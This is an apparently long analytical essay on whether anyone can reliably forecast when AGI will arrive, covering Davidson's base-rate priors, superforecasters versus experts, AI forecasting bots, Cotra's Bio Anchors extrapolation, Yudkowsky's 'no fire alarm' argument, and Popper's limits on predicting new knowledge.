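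Suppose that *p* is 1/300, Davidson's central estimate. Counting 1956 as the first year, there had been 65 failed years by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 was therefore 1/(300 + 65) = 1/365, and the chance of failure was 364/365. If 2021 failed too, the chance of failure in 2022 was 365/366, and so on up to 378/379 in 2035. To find the chance that all 15 years fail, multiply the fractions:

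364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of AGI within the 15 years is 1 − 364/379, or about 4%. Davidson counted 64 failed years and looked 16 years ahead, to 2036, which gives 4.2%.

The answer depends mostly on *p*. An old rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace amounts to setting *p* at 1/2, which gives about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 researchers had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson instead chose *p* by looking at reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The last column below applies the formula to each, again with 65 failed years:

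| Reference class | *p* | Chance of AGI in the next 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 11.6% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.0% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.4% |
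| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.2% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.0% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant and the conjectures the least relevant. For the first class, he listed 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so for his conservative estimate he assumed only a 25% chance of success in the first century.

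The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the number of AI researchers or in the computing power used to train AI systems, many more trials fit into each year, because both were growing quickly. With *p* still derived from 1/300 per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when Davidson counts researchers' work and to 15% when he counts computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, a weighted average that included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18%.

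These figures undermine the common argument that seventy years of failure show AGI is not coming. If the chance of success was 1/100 in the first year, 65 years of failure reduce it only to 1/165. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

But the formula is only a starting point. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failed years. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI over the following 15 years is then 1 − 370/385, or 3.9%, almost the same as in 2021. The enormous progress of the past five years does not change the result, because the only evidence the calculation uses is whether AGI has arrived. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and a good forecaster would adjust for the progress.

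### Short questions and long forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. In the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers also chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasts of AGI often cover decades, and Davidson's 4% is below the 10% minimum. Someone who can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance in next spring's elections may be unable to tell 1% from 4% for a technology in 2035.

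Forecasters can reply that their accuracy declines slowly as they look further ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But the result does not show whether any of this advantage remains when forecasting ten years ahead.

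A better reply is that nobody else has the right kind of record either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. This applies to practitioners as much as to superforecasters. A good record on other kinds of questions is still better than no record, if at least some of the skill carries over. Forecasters can also revise their estimates every few months, so if AGI approaches gradually, the question will eventually become the kind they have proved they can forecast well. Those later estimates will not help a government that has to decide now whether to spend ten years preparing.

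### A technology without precedent

The usual method also needs a reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which one AGI belongs to. In the table above, the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than 20, and most of that range comes from different readings of a single class. Someone could get an even lower number by arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and counting failures from 5000 BC. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would then be about 0.2%. Davidson replies that technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so those years should count for much less. Weighting each year by its technological progress brings the figure back to about 3%.

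Base rates also go out of date. The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from a time when only people worked on them. AI systems have since solved important open problems, so a forecaster would now need to use a higher rate.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's method, objected that there is no clear "first trial" for AGI and no sensible probability to give it, and called the result "useless". Davidson argues that the method does not require research to consist literally of separate trials. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

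Disagreement over reference classes is a good reason to distrust any single figure, and Davidson did not ask readers to trust one. The classes are more useful for ruling out extreme views that rest on history alone. They justify neither near-certainty that AGI will come within 15 years nor a belief that it is impossible. Someone who holds either view needs evidence about the technology itself, which practitioners are better placed to judge.

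### One expert with a causal model

Some participants in online debates about AGI would rather have one forecast from an expert who understands the possible routes to it than forecasts from any number of generalists. They argue that base rates and intuitions work for elections because elections resemble one another. But someone who has no idea how AGI might work, they say, cannot tell whether a new result removes the last obstacle or one of a hundred, and adding more such people to the pool does not supply the missing knowledge.

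The evidence that generalists beat experts is also weaker than many people believe. A popular claim is that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. Yagudin and colleagues traced this claim to a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and part of its advantage came from how it combined their answers. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse.

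In the best study that Yagudin and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers thought it possible, with 40% confidence, that subject knowledge matters more in complex fields such as machine learning. They suggested looking for competent researchers who enjoy forecasting.

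Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that most of these studies did not include superforecasters. He also thought it wrong to set the two groups against each other, since the best results come from combining them. But studies that left out superforecasters also cannot show that superforecasters beat experts.

A stronger reply is that we still have to choose which experts to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Many of them have a causal model, and most of those models must be wrong about the date. Tetlock's hedgehogs also had causal models, and relying on them made their forecasts worse. An expert with a good model should be able to use it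 to predict what AI will do next year, and anyone can score those predictions. The objection is therefore a reason to look for experts who are also proven forecasters, rather than to ignore track records.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have their own forecasting records. In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times.

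Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in FutureEval, where a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing forecasters by their results matters for bots as well as people.

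The comparison with superforecasters is less certain. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

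Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. According to *The copier line*, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price. A system that copied market prices would only repeat what human traders already thought about AGI.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the systems' main advantage is speed. In half an hour a system can do research that would take him a week, so it can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question. This makes AI good at the method superforecasters already use, but it cannot find a precedent where none exists. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* were also short-range. All of them resolved within five months, and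 a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), considers it an open question how far the systems' success extends to other kinds of forecast.

AI could eventually help answer the objection about long-range forecasts. Developers already test their systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. If someone trained a capable model solely on text from before 2016, it could make ten-year forecasts that researchers could score the same day. Human forecasters cannot take that test because they already know what happened.

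## The case for judging the argument, whoever makes it

Trusting practitioners or proven forecasters makes sense for someone who cannot check the reasoning behind a claim, but the source matters much less to someone who can. Once a computer has verified every line of a mathematical proof, it makes no difference whether a professor or a teenager wrote it, because the check is better evidence that the proof is sound than the author's reputation.

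Few arguments about strong AI can be checked so completely. Most combine premises that only a specialist can assess with inferences that anyone can follow. A reader might take a neuroscientist's word for how often neurons fire, but can still judge what that implies about computers. Credentials also stop helping when equally qualified people disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, so the reader has to look at their reasons.

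### The brain as an existence proof

The argument that the brain shows strong AI is possible has three premises. Humans have general intelligence. That intelligence comes from the brain, a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else. And if one arrangement of matter can do something, no law of physics prevents people from building another that does it too. It follows that a machine with general intelligence is physically possible.

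A reader can judge this argument with almost no technical knowledge. Someone who believes that thought requires an immaterial soul will reject the second premise. The third is more modest than it looks, because it lets the builder copy the brain in any material that turns out to be necessary. Searle could have accepted it, since he believed a sufficiently brain-like artificial nervous system would think. The conclusion that a digital computer would be enough requires a further premise, such as Deutsch's universality of computation. Several arguments that strong AI is impossible are objections to that premise.

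The brain is an existence proof, but it doesn't show how hard the machine would be to build. In a comment on *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader called Stuart suggested asking whether something like an unbuilt technology already exists, whether we understand how that thing works, and whether present technology can approach it without new ideas. Stuart thought AI passed only the first test, which put it roughly where flight had been in 1200. When another reader asked in later years whether he still agreed, he first said "less" and eventually "nope", because his own research had made him more optimistic about understanding intelligence. He had changed his answer to the last two questions, though the existence proof was only as strong as before.

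### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler wanted to show that people could build molecular machines, including "assemblers" that would make products by positioning molecules. Enzymes do something similar, but nothing in nature closely resembles the machines he had in mind. His method, exploratory engineering, is to design a device on paper and calculate from established physics whether it would work.

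Since nobody is about to build the device, the designer can choose parts that are easy to analyse and leave large safety margins. If a calculation shows that a molecular gear would survive ten times the expected load, the gear would still hold even if the calculation were wrong by a factor of five. A crude calculation can therefore support a firm conclusion that some design would work, but it does not identify the best design or a way to manufacture it.

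Drexler understood that the method cannot predict dates. At a Senate hearing, Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010. He replied that he knew how to calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He added that fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications. Nobody has built such an assembler, but a missed date does not refute his calculations, because he did not derive the date from them.

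Yudkowsky defended this kind of reasoning against people who called molecular machines pseudoscience because nobody had ever seen one. He argued that this objection is a loose generalisation and cannot outweigh precise physical models. Anyone who says that a simulated gear would behave differently in reality must, in his view, either find a flaw in the simulation or propose new physics. But he acknowledged that nobody had calculated the behaviour of a whole factory atom by atom. He considered it a best guess that such a factory was possible, not yet an established scientific result.

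The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought the hardest question was how to make the devices, and that "assembler" merely named something nobody knew how to do. The method doesn't resolve this objection, because showing that a machine would work doesn't show that people can get from today's tools to that machine.

For AI, the closest equivalent is the roadmap for emulating a brain that an Econlib reader recommended to Arnold Kling. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, but a designer can allow for this by assuming more than is probably necessary. If simulating whole neurons is not enough, one can simulate their parts, which takes much more computing power. This works like Drexler's safety margins and has the same limitation. It supports the claim that strong AI is possible in principle, but it does not show when anyone could afford the computing power.

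### From Moravec to Cotra

Predicted dates for strong AI come from extrapolation. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec began estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. His best-known estimate, from the late 1990s, starts with the retina. The retina picks out edges and movement in images of about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A computer program needed about 100 instructions per point to do the same, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10<sup>9</sup>, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup>.

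The remaining question is when a computer that fast will be affordable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the price of computing had fallen exponentially through several changes of technology, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and would keep falling when microchips reached their limits. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil predicted the late 2020s, as did Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

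A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program. Modern AI learns from data, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2020 report usually called "Bio Anchors" how much computation it would take to train such a program. Her target was transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

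Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) per second. She raised this to 10<sup>16</sup> for a model using 2020 algorithms, then estimated how much data the model would need. Training would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if the model could learn from feedback every second or so, and many millions of times more if feedback came only after months or years of work.

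She also considered different "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32 (about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and the computation all animal brains performed over evolutionary history (about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP). She weighted each of six anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

### A worked extrapolation

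Suppose that training strong AI with 2020 algorithms takes 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. In 2020 a dollar buys 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the largest budget for a training run is $1 million, so the largest affordable run is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That is 10<sup>12</sup> times too small.

The gap then closes in three ways. The largest budget grows tenfold every four years until it reaches $100 billion in 2040, after which nobody can afford more. The price of computation falls tenfold every eight years. Better algorithms reduce the computation required tenfold every eight years, an improvement of about a third each year.

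| | 2020 | 2040 | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>19.5</sup> | 10<sup>20.5</sup> |
| Largest budget | $10<sup>6</sup> | $10<sup>11</sup> | $10<sup>11</sup> |
| Largest affordable run (FLOP) | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>30.5</sup> | 10<sup>31.5</sup> |
| Computation required (FLOP) | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>32.5</sup> | 10<sup>31.5</sup> |

The lines cross in 2048, close to Cotra's median of 2050. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters:

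| Change | Year the lines cross |
|---|---|
| The budget stops growing at $10 billion | 2052 |
| The price falls tenfold every four years | 2039 |
| Training takes 1,000 times less computation | 2038 |
| Training takes 1,000 times more computation | 2060 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2034 |

Of these changes, faster algorithmic progress moves the date most. But the uncertainty about the computation required is much wider than a factor of 1,000. The lines would have crossed in 2022 with the lifetime anchor of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and would cross in 2072 with the evolution anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

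### How the estimate has changed

The last row of the table is roughly what happened. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and faster growth in computing power, effective training computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A gap of 10<sup>12</sup> takes 22 years to close at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but only 12 years at 10.7-fold.

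Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower because researchers could not measure it as directly, but it was faster. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Alexander thinks the decisive mistake was about algorithmic progress, but *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating the computation required, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives some support to both views. It revises a 2023 model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's work, from which he expected full automation of the economy around 2040. New growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. A new estimate of the computation required, based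 on how much AI research current systems could already automate, alone moved it to 2032. With both changes and some allowance for slowing investment, the date was about 2030. The AI Futures Project's original model, another successor to Cotra's, did not use brain-based estimates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which revises that model, it estimated the computation required for an automated programmer from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete.

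In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the example above, that correction alone would bring the date forward by four years.

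In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She also expected that by then the best system would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours and wrote that no solid trend now ruled out full automation soon.

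### Why expert agreement may come late

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that experts can't be relied on to agree in good time. If they could, everyone else could ignore these arguments and wait. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

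Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for AGI. Researchers tend to think AGI is far away when they cannot see how to build it. But the first people to build it will know more than the average researcher, who may still see no way to do it when a leading group has almost finished. He cites pioneers of flight and nuclear fission who misjudged how close their own breakthroughs were.

Researchers also judge how far off strong AI is by how hard their daily work feels. Yudkowsky estimates that one student can do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. But the work never feels easy to leading researchers, because companies do not pay them to do what a student can do in a week.

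He also suspected that many confident forecasts were not based on any model. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively replied. Their answers were a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, an unexpected advance raised the best Winograd scores, though not to 80%.

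One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. An estimate can therefore be reasonable even if it stays the same until the last moment and gives no warning.

None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky accepts that people also say "fifty years" when AGI really is fifty years away. Another reader objected that seeing no sign of strong AI is still some evidence that nobody is close to it. Oren Etzioni argued that there would be clear warning signs, or "canaries". *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum reply, points out that the signs would help only if they appeared long before AGI.

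Events since 2017 have partly supported Yudkowsky. He said researchers were waiting for signs such as an AI that seemed clever in conversation. Such systems now exist, and researchers still disagree about AGI. However, expert forecasts of when it will arrive have moved decades closer despite the disagreement, so a shift in opinion may serve as a warning even if experts never reach a consensus.

### Weak steps in long arguments

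Cotra's report is more than 200 pages long, and a reader who finds each step plausible can easily overrate the conclusion. An argument that depends on ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has about a 35% chance of being sound (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

This is a serious problem for exploratory engineering, where one bad part can ruin the device. Errors do less damage to extrapolations. In the example above, a 1,000-fold error in the computation required moved the date by 10 or 12 years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date, as the title of *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests.

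An expert's one-line verdict also rests on a series of steps, but nobody else can inspect them. Cotra published her steps, so a pseudonymous blogger called Nostalgebraist could object that her elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. The blogger's main complaint, about the falling price of computing, mattered little in the end. But Nostalgebraist also pointed out how little work had gone into estimating algorithmic progress, and that estimate turned out to be badly wrong.

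A forecast's published inputs can also be tested sooner than its date. In 2022 a tournament asked superforecasters about computing prices, spending and algorithms. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar found that putting their answers into Cotra's model moved its median from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow much more slowly. The superforecasters thought the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. That figure was out of date by 2023, whereas a forecast of 2090 published without its inputs could have gone unchallenged for decades.

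### What outsiders leave out

An outsider can reason well and still miss something that every insider knows. Cotra's error about prices came partly from using chip rental rates, when large companies pay two to three times less. Publishing the argument lets insiders supply what is missing, and Cotra credited other researchers with several of the ideas behind her 2022 revision. Insiders can miss things too, and Yudkowsky described their tendency to imagine the future with today's tools.

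But judging the argument only works if knowledgeable people reply to it in detail. Several scientists dismissed Drexler's early work as science fiction without naming a mistake in it, which gave outsiders very little help in judging it. A sceptical reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay also appealed to credentials, counting it against Drexler that he had no university post. But the same reader objected that no experiment had shown Drexler's scaling laws to hold for machinery so small and complex, an objection Drexler's supporters could try to answer.

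### Plausible and sound arguments

The hardest objection to answer is that a lay reader cannot tell a sound technical argument from one that only seems sound. Two papers on molecular gears may look equally convincing to someone who cannot follow the physics, however carefully they read.

A lay reader can still catch some mistakes. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Both forecasts can't be right, because an extra 30 years cannot make the event less likely. A reader can also ask for predictions about the next two years, as Yudkowsky asked the panel, or ask a critic which step of the argument is wrong.

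After these checks, the reader still needs specialists to judge whether a molecular gear would hold or how fast algorithms will improve, and has to decide which specialists to believe. But a reader who has worked through the extrapolation can ask them better questions. For example, "How quickly are algorithms improving, and how do you know?" is closer to what an AI researcher studies than "When will AGI arrive?"

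## The case that nobody is qualified to judge

There may be nobody, specialists included, who is in a position to know when AGI will arrive. Practitioners understand today's systems and good forecasters understand probability, but neither skill guarantees insight into when a machine will first do all the intellectual work that people can. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School argued in *The seer-sucker theory* that people pay heavily for the predictions of economists and stock analysts even though the evidence suggests they are wasting their money. If he is right, the demand for AGI forecasts doesn't show that anyone can make good ones.

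### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists used to disagree about how good experts were. Those who mostly studied professions such as clinical psychology found biased and mistaken judgments, while those who studied fields such as physics found experts who outdid novices at almost everything. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that both groups were right about the experts they had studied, and that performance depended on the task. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed badly. The successful professions tended to have predictable problems, plenty of practice and good feedback, and to judge things that did not change much. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts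 of their work and bad at others.

In 2009 two psychologists with opposite reputations came to a similar view. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell when a house was about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. His assessments turned out to be almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

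Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that skilled intuition is simply recognition, and set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who questioned them found that some of the signs they relied on were missing from the medical literature.

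An expert's confidence is weak evidence that the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein warn especially about professionals who get good feedback on one task and carry their confidence over to another. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

### AGI and the next benchmark

Predicting AGI fails both conditions. Predicting how well AI will score on a benchmark a few months from now comes much closer to meeting them:

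| | Spotting an infection | Next quarter's benchmark scores | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular cues | Signs that recur from one infant to the next | Past scores and growth in computing power | Nobody knows which signs come before AGI |
| Practice | Many sick infants | Many models and tests each year | No completed case |
| Feedback | A blood test soon afterwards | A published score within months | None until AGI arrives, and perhaps a dispute then |

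Someone who predicted in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2050 has had ten years without AGI and learned almost nothing about whether the date was right. The same person may have guessed correctly hundreds of times which experiments would work. That kind of feedback makes people overconfident about other tasks, such as predicting when AGI will arrive.

Benchmark forecasters have better evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers trends in computing power informative, along with scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with more computation and data. But it notes that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so forecasters have to keep learning new ones. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without making the models more capable. A forecaster could therefore become very good at predicting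 scores while remaining bad at predicting what AI can do.

The two conditions apply to intuition, and a defender of Cotra's method could reply that she did a calculation. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas often beat people when cues are weak, because a formula weighs the cues the same way every time. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas did better in 63 and people did better in 8. But a reliable formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and stable conditions. Cotra's calculation had none of these, because AGI has no agreed measure and no earlier cases, and the conditions of AI research change every year.

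Kahneman and Klein went further and called long-term political forecasting impossible, partly because Tetlock's experts had done so badly at it. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The example shows that nobody could have foreseen much of what happened, but a person in 1900 could have predicted that far more homes would have electricity by 1950, whoever ruled Germany. Whether anyone can forecast AGI depends partly on whether it will come from steady investment, like electrification, or from one person's unexpected idea.

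### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the belief, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that laws of history reveal what must come next. He thought the course of history was unpredictable as a matter of logic, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can scientifically predict. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason why the growth of knowledge can't be predicted: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have had the knowledge that others discovered later.

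If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, it is hard to say how long people will take to find it, because nobody can describe it. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so this is a serious problem for anyone who predicts the year AGI will arrive.

Popper's second objection applies to extrapolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. Unlike a law of nature, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. The falling price of computing and the improvement of algorithms are both trends in this sense, and algorithms turned out to improve much faster than Cotra had assumed.

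The argument rules out less than it seems to. Popper said that it applied only to developments that depend on new knowledge, and that it still allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions. If existing methods are enough to build AGI, its arrival depends mostly on money, chips and engineering, and his argument has much less force. People can also predict a technology without knowing how to build it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century. Most AGI forecasts likewise describe what a machine will do and leave open how it will work.

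Mises Wire also objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. It compares him to a teacher who tells a class that they will miss some questions because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The teacher's reason is trivially true, but it doesn't show that there are any answers the students don't know. But the objection does little to help forecasters, because the article also expects unforeseen discoveries to shape history.

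Popper's argument counts equally against confident sceptics. Someone who says that AGI is centuries away is also making a prediction about future knowledge, because they are predicting that nobody will soon find the missing idea. Forecasters can also estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be, as Davidson did with his base rates. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise date, but not to reject a rough probability.

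### A question without a profession

Even a question that someone could answer in principle may have no experts yet. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky listed the questions behind his forecast of transformative AI. They involved fields as far apart as animal behaviour and economic history. He concluded that no job or credential makes someone an expert on the whole question, and that no established field studies it.

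Karnofsky did not think AI researchers could forecast AI progress alone. He compared relying on them to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since those companies know only part of the answer. He also doubted that this forecasting belonged in a university department, because it is more like predicting who will win an election than studying how elections work.

More people do this work now than in 2021, including researchers at Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, whose models others can examine. But in 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still found too little independent testing of influential models and called for the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models receive.

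The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours looked for experts on behalf of readers who had no expertise of their own. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that it found only groups "with different weaknesses":

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | See the next models first | Gain from hype; too optimistic in the past |
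| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | Understand the technology | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | 2029 | Good at near-term questions | Seem unusually interested in AI |
| Superforecasters in a tournament, 2022 | about 2047 | Good at near-term questions | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, 2023 | about 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI | Selected for interest in AI |

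The dates are not strictly comparable. Company leaders gave no clear definition, the researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, and the other groups used a Metaculus definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours criticises that definition as too strict because it requires a robot to handle objects, and too lenient because it doesn't require the ability to finish long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

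If the groups really had different weaknesses, their errors would partly cancel out and their average forecast would be better than most of the individual ones. But four of the five groups consist largely of people with a special interest in AI, so an average could repeat their shared bias. The superforecasters in the tournament are the exception, but they badly underestimated spending on AI. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group and concludes that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030.

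### Probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case against estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and physics suggests how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no similar past cases and no such theory to use.

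That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Track records may not reveal who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never answers below 1%. If *p* is the true chance, that forecaster's extra Brier error is (0.01 − *p*)² when *p* is below 0.01, and zero otherwise. With true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average extra error is

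0.01³/3 ≈ 0.0000003 per question

Luck changes scores by so much more than this that it would take around a trillion questions to identify the better forecaster.

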